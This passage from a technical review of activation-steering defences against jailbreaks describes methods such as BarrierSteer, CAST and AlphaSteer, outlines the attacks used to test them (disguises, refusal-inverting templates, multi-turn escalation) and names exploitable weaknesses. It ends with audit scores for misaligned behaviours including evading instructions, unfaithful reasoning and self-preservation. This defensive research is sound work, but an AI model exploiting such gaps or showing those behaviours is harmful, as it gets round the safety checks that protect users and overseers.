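CAST applies its refusal vector either at full strength or not at all. Both prompts fall on the same side of the threshold, so CAST either applies the full vector to the harmless prompt or leaves the model unprotected against the harmful one.

AlphaSteer protects harmless prompts, but it can miss a jailbreak whose state resembles theirs. In the toy example, a jailbreak at $(1,1,0)$ lies entirely in the plane of harmless states, so the projection removes all of it and the model answers as if there were no defence. AlphaSteer also has no ReLU, so it can push a jailbreak away from refusal, as it does at $(1,1,-1)$, where $a\cdot h = -0.5$. An attacker who can shift the third coordinate far enough could exploit this, although nobody has reported such an attack.

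An adapter can also wrongly steer harmless prompts that are unlike its training data. AlphaSteer would add twice the refusal direction to a harmless state at $(1,1,4)$, more than it adds to the harmful prompt it was trained on. The score in Hegazy and colleagues' controller has no upper limit either, and they mention incoherent text as a possible result. CLEAR's gate cannot exceed 1, so at worst it applies the LoRA at full strength to a harmless prompt.

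*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how some of these methods handle similar prompts. For each model, the researchers gathered 50 prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from it. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that resembled it. Five of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure and five reused its alarming words. A classifier counted refusals, agreeing with human judges in 92.6% of a sample.

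| Model | Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| | constant refusal vector | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| | CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| | AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | no steering | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| | constant refusal vector | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| | CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
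| | AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |

Selective steering was clearly better than a constant vector, but Llama still refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours under both selective methods. General tests can miss these refusals completely. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score barely changed, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26 points.

On Llama, AlphaSteer's losses came mainly from harmless requests that shared the harmful request's structure rather than its words. Its steering seems to depend on a request's form as well as its intent. On Gemma, the steered model answered nearly all the harmless neighbours but lost ten points on MMLU, the opposite of CAST's problem. This is probably because MMLU's long prompts, each with five worked examples, differ greatly from the everyday instructions that dominate AlphaSteer's harmless data, so their hidden states extend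 into directions AlphaSteer treats as unused. If so, adding prompts in this format to the harmless data should help, but it would shrink the null space.

The results on nearby prompts also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the nearby harmless ones, the best balance of any method on any of the four models. This result may not carry over to another model, so developers should repeat the test on their own model, using harmless prompts that share the wording, structure and format of the attacks they expect.

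CAST, CLEAR, and the controller from Hegazy and colleagues all fix their decision before the model writes anything, a limit that better training data cannot remove. A gate that recomputes its value at every token can still react once the replies diverge. *CLEAR* lists multi-turn attacks as outside its scope but includes a trial in which an attacker perturbs the hidden states directly.

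## Steering token by token during generation

A gate that reads only the prompt treats every reply to that prompt the same way. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different replies. If one in twenty replies to a request for a crime story ends up including usable instructions, the gate can steer all twenty or none. Its decision also becomes less reliable as the reply gets longer, because the 300th token may depend more on the 299 before it than on the request.

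A controller can instead measure the risk again at every token. Lowet and Kurzeja's gated adapter does this using only the current hidden state. Other controllers also use recent changes in the hidden state, a forecast of where the reply is heading, or a count of recent warnings.

### Learning where the safe region ends

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, borrowed a tool that engineers use to keep robots out of dangerous positions. Their method, BarrierSteer, learns a function $b(h)$ that assigns a safety score to each hidden state. The safe set contains all hidden states that score at least a threshold $\delta$:

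$$\mathcal C = \{h : b(h) \ge \delta\}.$$

Tran and colleagues set $\delta = 0$ in their experiments, so the sign of $b$ decides whether a state counts as safe.

To train $b$, they ran each model on 320 harmful requests under nine kinds of jailbreak and had a classifier label every reply as safe or unsafe. Each token's hidden state at layer 20 inherits the label of the whole reply, which gives about 2.75 million labelled states per model. They train four networks, $b_1$ to $b_4$, on the loss

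$$\sum_{h\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(-b_k(h)\big) + \lambda \sum_{h\ \text{unsafe}} \text{ReLU}\big(\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\lambda$ weights the unsafe states and $\varepsilon$ is a margin. A safe state must score at least zero on all four networks, but an unsafe state only has to fail one. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an unsafe state whose lowest score is $-0.1$ still costs 0.4. For Qwen2-1.5B, the four networks have 23.6 million parameters, about 1.5% of the model's size.

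The inherited labels are crude because a harmful reply often opens with a harmless sentence, whose hidden states are then labeled unsafe too. This can cause false alarms, but it also trains $b$ to detect early signs that a reply will become harmful.

### The smallest correction

Engineers call $b$ a *control barrier function* if the system can always be steered so that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,b(h) \ge -\alpha\,\big(b(h)-\delta\big).$$

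The score may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches the threshold. Multiplying by $e^{\alpha t}$ and rearranging shows that $(b-\delta)\,e^{\alpha t}$ can never decrease, so

$$b(h(t))-\delta \ \ge\ \big(b(h(0))-\delta\big)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

A path that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. If it starts outside, its shortfall shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its size in each unit of time. BarrierSteer's steering strength is $\alpha$, which is a rate of recovery rather than a multiplier on a fixed vector.

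To use this condition, the controller needs a model of how the hidden state moves. Tran and colleagues count one token as one unit of time and take the planned move to be the latest change, $u_0 = h_t - h_{t-1}$. They assume that the controller can replace it with any other move $u$. By the chain rule, $b$ then changes at the rate $\nabla b \cdot u$, and the controller looks for the allowed move closest to the planned one:

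$$\min_u \|u-u_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(h_t)\cdot u + \alpha\,\big(b(h_t)-\delta\big) \ge 0.$$

The allowed moves fill one side of a flat boundary, so the shortest way to reach them is straight along the gradient $g = \nabla b(h_t)$. The solution is

$$u^* = u_0 + \frac{\text{ReLU}\big(\alpha(\delta-b(h_t)) - g\cdot u_0\big)}{\|g\|^2}\;g,$$

and the controller replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u^*$.

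Suppose $b = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.3$, $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, $u_0 = (-0.5, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The score is 0.2 below the threshold, so the condition requires $g \cdot u \ge 0.2$. The planned move gives $g \cdot u_0 = -0.3$, which is 0.5 too low. Since $g$ has length 1, the controller adds $0.5\,g = (0.3, 0.4)$, and the corrected move is $(-0.2, 0.4)$. This satisfies the condition exactly, because $0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

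The correction is stronger in practice than $\alpha$ suggests. The controller measures $b$ and its gradient at $h_t$ but applies the new move from $h_{t-1}$. If $b$ is linear, then $g\cdot u_0 = b(h_t) - b(h_{t-1})$, and whenever the controller makes a correction, the steered state scores

$$b(h_{t-1}) + \alpha\,\big(\delta - b(h_t)\big).$$

The controller thus undoes the drop in the score since the previous token and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortfall. In the example, if the previous state is $(1,1)$, the model's own next state is $(0.5, 1)$. With a linear $b$, the previous state scores 0.4, the model's own next state scores 0.1, and the steered state $(0.8, 1.4)$ scores 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the steered state would still score 0.402.

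This helps explain why tiny values of $\alpha$ work. On Qwen2-1.5B, $\alpha = 0.001$ cut the success rate of the nine jailbreaks from 23.9% to 0.2%, although a shortfall that shrinks by only 0.1% per token would last for hundreds of tokens. But small values barely change the score of a reply that stays outside the safe set. If the score is 0.1 at two tokens in a row, $\alpha = 0.01$ raises it only to 0.102. An attack that keeps the score low from the first token could exploit this.

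### What the guarantee covers

*Barrier Steering* proves that if the hidden state moves as the local model assumes, either the learned function $b$ stays above its threshold or its shortfall shrinks exponentially.

That assumption is strong for a language model. A robot's position changes gradually, but $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ belong to different tokens, so the move between them includes the change of token. The gradient describes $b$ accurately only near $h_t$, and a correction can carry the hidden state well beyond that region. Tran and colleagues therefore say that one correction may not land in the safe set. Their published algorithm also makes no correction until the hidden state has left the safe set. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the barrier condition would let a score of 0.5 fall by only 0.02 in one step, whereas BarrierSteer lets it fall to 0.3 before making a correction.

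Even a perfect controller would guarantee only the score from $b$, not the safety of the text. If $b$ gives a safe score to a harmful reply in an unfamiliar cipher, the reply satisfies every condition in the theorem. The layers after layer 20 can also turn a state with a safe score into harmful text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge both problems and claim no worst-case guarantee about the text.

### BarrierSteer on four models

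Tran and colleagues tested the method on 80 harmful requests held out from training, using the same nine jailbreak methods. They also ran an adaptive attack, not used in training, that searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table compares BarrierSteer with SaP, a 2025 method that draws linear boundaries around a safe region and finds each correction by gradient descent.

| Model | Defence | Nine jailbreaks, success rate | Adaptive attack, success rate | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
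|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 19.5% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| | SaP | 8.0% | 67.3% | 33.3% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | none | 51.2% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| | SaP | 23.9% | 70.0% | 15.6% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 6.1% | 72.0% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 20.9% |
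| | SaP | 6.9% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 46.6% | 20.9% |
| | BarrierSteer | 1.3% | 1.6% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | none | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| | SaP | 5.4% | 63.3% | 29.5% | 55.7% | 12.6% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the jailbreaks it had trained on, even for new requests, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. Its results against the adaptive attack were less uniform. On Gemma, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at one value of $\alpha$, but that is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 23 points. At the other six values, it succeeded 64 to 73% of the time, so the defence did little for this model.

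The results also depend on the choice of $\alpha$. The text of *Barrier Steering* gives 0.01 for the main results, but its sweep over $\alpha$ shows that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from 0.1. On Ministral, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased refusals of harmless questions from 21% to 68% and cut GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 10%. Lowering it to 0.01 let the adaptive attack succeed 61% of the time. An operator would need to run such a sweep for each model, preferably on different prompts from those used for the final test.

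The halved GSM8K score on Qwen2-1.5B probably has little to do with barriers. BarrierSteer at $\alpha = 0.001$ lowered the score to between 12% and 13%, but so did a constant steering vector, removing a direction, and SaP. Such different interventions are unlikely to cause the same loss independently, so the cause may be something they share, such as the code that edits this model's hidden states.

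Tran and colleagues tested whether the direction of the correction matters by using the learned barrier on Gemma only to trigger older forms of steering. Adding a constant vector whenever the barrier was triggered left the jailbreak success rate at 18.2%, and removing a direction brought it to 12.5%, compared with 0.0% for BarrierSteer. But the constant vector had barely worked even when applied at every token (19.0%), so a better vector would have made the test fairer.

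BarrierSteer is fast because it calculates each correction with a formula. On Qwen2-1.5B, a correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with its usual 100 optimisation steps. Many tokens need no correction, so the difference over whole replies was smaller. Generating the replies to one set of harmful requests took 35.3 seconds without a defence, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP.

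### Merging several barriers

The simple formula for $u^*$ handles one barrier. To enforce $K$ of them, Tran and colleagues merge them into a single function,

$$B(h) = -\frac1\kappa \ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\,(b_k(h)-\delta)},$$

which is a smooth stand-in for the smallest of the margins $b_k(h)-\delta$. It never exceeds the smallest margin, so $B \ge 0$ implies that the state passes every barrier. With margins of 0.2 and 0.5 and $\kappa = 10$, $B$ is 0.195. With $\kappa = 1$, it is $-0.35$, although both barriers rate the state as safe.

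This matters for their most striking result on merging. They trained a separate barrier on Qwen2-1.5B for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. The unsteered model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. However, the merge used $\kappa = 0.01$. If all the margins are equal, this makes $B$ lower than each margin by $\ln(14)/0.01 \approx 264$. The controller would then treat almost any state it corrects as far outside the safe set and push it very hard.

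At $\kappa$ of 2 or more, where $B$ is closer to the smallest margin, 7.6 to 9.0% of replies were harmful, which is worse than with a single barrier. Solving the problem with all 14 barriers unmerged reduced this to 1.8%. Combining barriers therefore helps, but part of the merged version's success probably comes from steering more strongly. Tran and colleagues give no over-refusal or skill scores for this experiment, so the side effects of the stronger steering are unknown. In their four-model comparison, where they merged four barriers with $\kappa = 100$, the gap between $B$ and the smallest margin is negligible.

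### Predicting where a reply is heading

A hidden state can look safe while the reply is already on course for harm. Control theorists handle this with *reachability*, which asks whether a system will enter a dangerous region later. For a model that follows one known path, the reachability value is the worst safety score from now on:

$$V(h_t) = \min\big\{\,b(h_t),\; V(h_{t+1})\,\big\}.$$

If the scores at four successive tokens are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and $-0.3$, a controller that uses only $b$ detects a problem at the fourth token. The reachability value is already $-0.3$ at the first token, so a controller that uses it can intervene three tokens earlier.

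Karnik and Bansal applied this idea to language models in 2025 under the name latent reachability. As Tran and colleagues describe it, their method learns safety values for hidden states and searches for a small change that moves the model away from unsafe regions. The controller can act before any harmful text appears, but it has to forecast the rest of the reply before the model has sampled it. If half the continuations from a hidden state are harmful, a cautious controller treats the state as dangerous and steers the harmless half as well.

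The contrast with BarrierSteer is smaller in practice than in theory, because BarrierSteer's labels also come from how the whole reply turned out. A clearer difference is that Karnik and Bansal search for a correction, while BarrierSteer computes one from a formula.

### A gate that remembers recent tokens

Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If a gate wrongly opens on 0.1% of harmless tokens, and its errors are independent, it will open at least once in 39% of harmless replies of 500 tokens. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce that share to about 0.05%. The improvement would be smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts, which makes errors cluster.

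Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, built a gate on this principle and put another gate on the prompt in front of it. Both use the same classifier, which computes a risk $p$ between 0 and 1. The prompt gate has three possible outcomes:

- At $p \ge 0.65$, the system returns a fixed refusal without running the model further.
- At $p < 0.30$, the model answers without steering or monitoring.
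- In between, the model answers while the second gate checks every token.

Steering switches on after the risk has exceeded 0.9 at two tokens and off after it has fallen below 0.7 at three. Suppose the risk at successive tokens is 0.80, 0.93, 0.95, 0.85, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.55. Steering starts at the third token, stays on when the risk drops to 0.85, and stops at the seventh token. With a single threshold, a risk hovering around it could switch steering on and off at every token, which the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 prevents. Yeon and colleagues say the crossings must be consecutive, but in their pseudocode a value between the thresholds leaves the counts unchanged, so 0.92, 0.85 and 0.93 would also start steering.

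The classifier's input and the steering directions both come from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each number by its own direction. Yeon and colleagues add a penalty for directions that treat related entries of the hidden state differently. They connect entries that tend to be active on the same prompts, and for a direction $f$ the penalty is

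$$\sum_{(m,n)} c_{mn}\left(\frac{f_m}{\sqrt{s_m}} - \frac{f_n}{\sqrt{s_n}}\right)^2.$$

The number $c_{mn}$ measures how strongly entries $m$ and $n$ are connected, and $s_m$ is the total strength of entry $m$'s connections. For two entries connected only to each other, a direction with values 0.7 and 0.7 has a penalty of 0, while one with values 0.7 and $-0.7$ has a penalty of 1.96.

On Llama-3-8B, this gives 262,144 directions across four layers. Yeon and colleagues keep about 5,200 that score well on smoothness, on predicting harm, and on changing the model's replies when they steer with them. When the token gate is open, they update the hidden state at each of the four layers by

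$$h' = h - 2.5\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\,\cos(h,d_i)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\delta_i$ is a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, chosen on validation prompts. With $w_i = 0.1$ and $\delta_i = +1$, a cosine of 0.4 moves the hidden state by $-0.1$ along $d_i$, and a cosine of $-0.4$ moves it by $+0.1$. A positive $\delta_i$ shrinks the hidden state's component along $d_i$, whether that component is positive or negative, and a negative $\delta_i$ enlarges it. Ordinary steering would push the hidden state the same way regardless of the cosine's sign.

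The next table gives results for the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no safety training. The refusal rates come from JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless requests.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.6% | 10.8% | 79.4% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder, both gates | 67.8% | 9.0% | 75.9% |
| With the added penalty, no gates | 73.1% | 11.4% | 65.7% |
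| With the added penalty, prompt gate only | 78.3% | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| With the added penalty, both gates | 84.6% | 5.7% | 74.7% |

Most of the recovery in mathematics comes from the prompt gate, and the token gate adds another two points. The full system generated 171 tokens per second, compared with 208 without steering.

Yeon and colleagues attribute the 17-point gain in refusals of harmful requests over the ordinary autoencoder to better steering directions. But both gates take their input from the autoencoder, so the penalty may also have improved detection. Using the new directions with the old gates would separate the two effects.

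Some of the other differences are hard to explain from the design. Yeon and colleagues say that the version with only the prompt gate steers the whole reply to a borderline prompt, while the token gate limits steering to risky stretches. This explains why refusals of harmless requests fell, but not why refusals of harmful requests rose by six points. The full system also refused fewer harmless requests than the unsteered model, even though low-risk prompts go to the unsteered model and a fixed refusal can only add to the number of refusals. A developer should reproduce these results before relying on them.

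The token gate also doesn't check replies to prompts that score below 0.30, so it misses harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, the cases where monitoring matters most. Checking every reply would fix this, but it would take more computation and cause more false alarms.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and the two parts can differ in safety. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored both parts from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, with higher scores for more harmful text. They tested 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each. They call it a *leak* when the reasoning scores 4 or more on some principle but the answer does not. In one leak, a model asked about poisoning food considered doses and how to hide the taste, then refused. In an *escape*, harmless-looking reasoning precedes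 a harmful answer.

The reasoning was on average more harmful than the answer in all 15 models, but the gap was small, at most 0.028 points. Serious failures were concentrated in a few models. Leaks matter most when users can see the reasoning or when other software stores or uses it, because a controller that acts only on the final answer intervenes too late. To catch escapes, the controller has to keep monitoring after the reasoning ends, even if nothing in the reasoning raised an alarm.

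Li and colleagues' own method computes the average hidden state of safe text and of unsafe text for each principle. It steers from the unsafe average towards the safe one, but only for principles where the current hidden state is closer to the unsafe average. If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the safe and unsafe averages and the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, this comparison reduces to

$$(\mu_u-\mu_s)\cdot h > \tfrac12\big(\|\mu_u\|^2-\|\mu_s\|^2\big).$$

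The method is therefore a set of 20 linear gates, each with its own steering direction. For example, if $\mu_s = (0,2)$ and $\mu_u = (2,0)$, a gate opens whenever the first entry of $h$ is larger than the second.

They tested it on three open models. The number of unsafe outputs, counting reasoning and answers together, fell as follows:

| Model | Prompts held out from the same sources | Prompts from other sources |
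|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 30.5% | 48.0% |

The largest reduction in unsafe reasoning was 77.2%. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general tests. The reductions are useful, but more than half of the unsafe outputs remained in every case.

Li and colleagues call the method "prompt-adaptive" and say that the gates use the "current hidden state". A developer who adopts the method should check the code to see which token supplies that state. If it is the last token of the prompt, the gates cannot respond to a leak or an escape as it develops. If the gates recompute at every token, they can respond, but they may also react when the model mentions a danger only to explain why it should refuse.

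### Models that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model typically starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several passes, often out of order. Its trajectory runs from pass to pass, and every position has a new hidden state at each pass. A rule such as "two risky tokens in a row" has no obvious meaning here, because the model may fill in the end of a sentence before its beginning.

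BarrierSteer's local model might suit generation that revises a block of text over successive passes better than ordinary generation. The controller could compare the same position from one pass to the next, so the planned move would not include a jump between the positions of two words. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work that used control barrier functions with diffusion models for planning. In text, though, a correction at one position can affect words on both sides, so a controller would have to recheck the whole block after each pass.

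## Measuring whether harmful output falls

Researchers test a defence by measuring how often an attacker gets a usable answer to a harmful request, with and without the adapter. The result depends on the attack, the judge and the length of the conversation. It can also depend on the order of the adapter's training documents, so a percentage from a single test is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

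### A test procedure

Lowet and Kurzeja's evaluation of Qwen3.5-4B has most of the parts of a sound test. It uses 259 harmful goals from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, where a goal is what the attacker wants to obtain, however the request is worded. The researchers kept the goals' categories of harm out of the training corpora, so an adapter could not succeed by recognising a familiar topic. With 259 goals, a measured rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 goals.

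The same goals then go through several types of attack, so that differences in success come from the attack and not from the topic. Lowet and Kurzeja used eight:

- Four are fixed single-turn disguises. They put the request in the past tense, turn it into a code-completion task, nest it in a harmless-looking task, or wrap it in a template meant to invert refusals.
- Two make many single-turn attempts. One sends 75 randomly distorted copies of a request, and the other lets an attacker model revise its prompt after each reply, with 15 prompts per goal.
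- Two are conversations. One escalates gradually from an innocent subject, and the other approaches the goal through related topics.

An attacker model has to hold the conversations with the defended model itself, since a transcript recorded against the undefended model would contain replies the defended model might never have given. The researchers also have to fix and publish the number of attempts, because every extra attempt raises the success rate per goal.

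The judge should score whether a reply would help someone do harm, not whether it contains refusal phrases. Lowet and Kurzeja used Claude Haiku 4.5 with the StrongREJECT rubric and checked a sample of its grades by hand. A test should also publish how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose a judge catches 95% of usable answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

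$$0.95\,p + 0.02\,(1-p).$$

A true fall from 50% to 10% then appears as a fall from 48.5% to 11.3%, and a perfect defence still scores 2%.

Sampling settings and limits on reply length must be the same with and without the defence. A short limit can cut off a reply before it becomes harmful, so Lowet and Kurzeja set a limit high enough that it cut off fewer than 1% of replies.

An evaluation should also compare the adapter with strong baselines: a system prompt, a refusal direction and an always-on LoRA. Lowet and Kurzeja tried 20 versions of a safety prompt and 20 of a prompt summarising the constitution, and found little difference among the versions of each. They tested the refusal direction at three strengths and picked the best using the same attacks and harmless questions as in their reported results, which if anything favours this baseline. They ran their trained adapters at the strength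 used in training.

Their constitution LoRA is always on, but they give no results for a LoRA trained directly on refusals, such as the one in *CLEAR*. Their control corpus is another baseline, which shows how much of an effect comes from training on any synthetic documents.

The researcher should train each adapter several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). They should also repeat the attacks after a long stretch of text.

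### Results of single-turn attacks

Lowet and Kurzeja report changes relative to the undefended model, which the table converts into the remaining attack success rate. Results for the trained adapters are averaged over three seeds. A few of the reported reductions are slightly larger than the starting rate, so these figures are accurate only to within a point or two.

| Defence | Four fixed disguises (mean) | 75 random variants | Revising attacker | Gradual escalation | Related topics |
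|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 76% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Safety prompt | 13% | 16% | 26% | 96% | 90% |
| Constitution prompt | 12% | 32% | 19% | 99% | 92% |
| Refusal direction | 11% | 24% | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Constitution LoRA | 3% | 26% | 19% | 89% | 77% |
| Difference LoRA | 4% | 13% | 3% | 75% | 59% |
| Constitution gated adapter | 9% | 48% | 35% | 86% | 76% |
| Difference gated adapter | 11% | 29% | 14% | 84% | 51% |
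| Control LoRA | 48% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| Control gated adapter | 57% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% | 88% |

A short system prompt did about as well against the fixed disguises as a refusal direction or a gated adapter, and only the LoRAs did clearly better. The revising attacker succeeded on 26% of goals against the system prompt, but on only 3% against the difference LoRA and 4% against the refusal direction. A developer who tested only fixed disguises would therefore overrate the prompt.

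If every random variant had the same independent chance of success, 76% over 75 attempts would mean 1.9% per attempt, and the difference LoRA's 13% would mean 0.19%. Real attempts are not independent, because some goals are much easier to obtain than others, but the calculation shows how a defence that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail on one goal in eight.

The control adapters made most single-turn attacks more successful. With the refusal-inverting template, the success rate rose from 56% to about 95%. The past-tense disguise was an exception. The control LoRA cut its success rate from 35% to 14%, although the control corpus contains nothing about ethics or harm. The difference LoRA cut it to 13%, and the constitution LoRA alone cut it to 5%. Training on the control documents evidently helped against this attack, and subtracting the control adapter removed part of the benefit.

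Ordinary steering vectors can do similar damage. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors that were learned from harmless data and meant to make Llama and Gemma models more compliant or better at producing JSON, a structured data format. The vectors weakened refusals, and attacks that adapted to the steered models succeeded up to 99% of the time. Steering made the models less likely to open with a refusal and moved the hidden states of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones. Li, Fastowski and colleagues, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors computed from contrasting examples consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, with larger increases under simple templates. Operators should therefore run harm tests on every steered model, even one steered only to change the format of its replies.

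### What remains under multi-turn attack

The difference adapters stand out most in conversations, where the remaining risk is also greatest. Under gradual escalation, the difference LoRA reduced the share of harmful goals for which the attacker got usable answers from 99.2% to about 75% on average. Under the related-topics attack, it reduced that share from 95.0% to about 59%.

Lowet and Kurzeja describe the difference adapters as more than three times as effective as refusal steering. This is true of the reduction in harmful output, which averaged about 30 points over the two attacks with the adapters and 8 points with refusal steering. An operator deciding whether to expose a dangerous capability, however, needs to know how much harmful output remains, which was 67% with the adapters and 90% with refusal steering.

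The escalating attacker had at most 20 queries per goal, including retries after a refusal. An attacker with more queries might succeed more often, so the remaining rates apply to that budget and are not an upper limit.

Neither form of adapter was better overall. Gradual escalation succeeded more often with the gated version than with the LoRA (84% vs. 75%), but the related-topics attack succeeded less often (51% vs. 59%). Subtracting the control adapter made both forms more effective against both attacks, even though the control adapters alone barely changed the success of escalation and slightly reduced that of the related-topics attack. This is further evidence against the "anti-refusal" explanation.

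### How much the training run matters

Results varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. With the three difference gated adapters, attacks using gradual escalation still succeeded 96%, 85% and 71% of the time, and those using the refusal-inverting template succeeded 44%, 26% and 5% of the time. The gated adapters always start training from the same values, so the runs differed only in the order of the documents and in which 128 documents helped decide when to stop.

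The three difference LoRAs improved defence against gradual escalation by 15.8, 21.6 and 34.3 points. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, but that margin covers only the choice of goals and the sampling of replies. It does not say what would happen if someone trained the adapter again. The standard deviation across the runs is 9.46 points, and with three runs the 95% interval for the average gain is

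$$23.9 \pm 4.30\times\frac{9.46}{\sqrt 3} \approx 23.9 \pm 23.5.$$

The multiplier is 4.30 rather than the usual 1.96 because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. By this calculation, the average gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 47 points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all three runs improved the defence against both conversational attacks.

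An operator deploys only one adapter, so they could train several and keep the best. Choosing the best run on the final test would exaggerate its strength, so the choice and the final measurement need separate sets of goals. The chosen adapter may also refuse more harmless questions, because for both forms of adapter the run with the strongest multi-turn defence also refused the largest number of harmless XSTest questions.

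### Long contexts

To test long contexts, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. They used only the refusal-inverting templates, because padding changed the other attacks' success too much even on the undefended model.

The templates' success rate against the undefended model also changed, from 55% without padding to 48% with 8,192 tokens of padding and 64% with 65,536. A fair test therefore compares each defended model with an undefended one given the same padding.

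By that comparison, the system prompts' protection weakened, while the refusal direction, the constitution adapters and the difference adapters remained effective at every length tested. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that prompts lose influence because they work through attention. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token safety prompt would receive half the weight alongside a 100-token attack, but only 0.15% once 65,536 tokens of filler were added. Trained attention heads do not spread their weight evenly, so the real decline may be less steep.

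This is good evidence for applying a defence at every token, but it comes from a narrow test. A long conversation contains the model's own earlier replies and a changing subject, neither of which appears in a block of text about horses. The prompt also had a handicap that an operator could remove by repeating the prompt just before the latest message. Including a repeated prompt as a baseline would show whether the adapters still do better without that handicap.

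### Three other model families

Lowet and Kurzeja repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which differ in origin and design. Llama is a conventional transformer, most of Gemma's attention layers take in only a limited window of recent tokens, and Nemotron combines attention with another way of carrying information forward. The adapters again generally improved defence against jailbreaks and reduced misaligned behaviour, though the effects were somewhat smaller and varied more between types of adapter.

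The researchers trained each adapter on Llama and Gemma with only one seed. On Qwen, changing the seed could shift the result by 40 points, so a weak result on Llama or Gemma might come from the model or from an unlucky seed. The replications make it less likely that the method depends on something peculiar to Qwen. They provide little evidence about which model or adapter benefits most, and none about models with more than eight billion parameters.

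### Misalignment audits

A jailbreak test measures how a model responds to people who are trying to get harmful output. Lowet and Kurzeja also used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to test whether the model behaves badly without being attacked. Claude Sonnet 5 played users and tools in scenarios of up to fifteen turns, and Claude Opus 5 scored the model's behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. They used ten scenarios for each of six behaviours. The next table gives the remaining scores, again averaged over seeds.

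| Behaviour | No defence | Refusal direction | Constitution gated | Difference gated | Difference LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyber, biological or chemical harm | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Deferring to users against better judgement | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 8.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Evading instructions | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Unfaithful reasoning | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
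| Self-preservation | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

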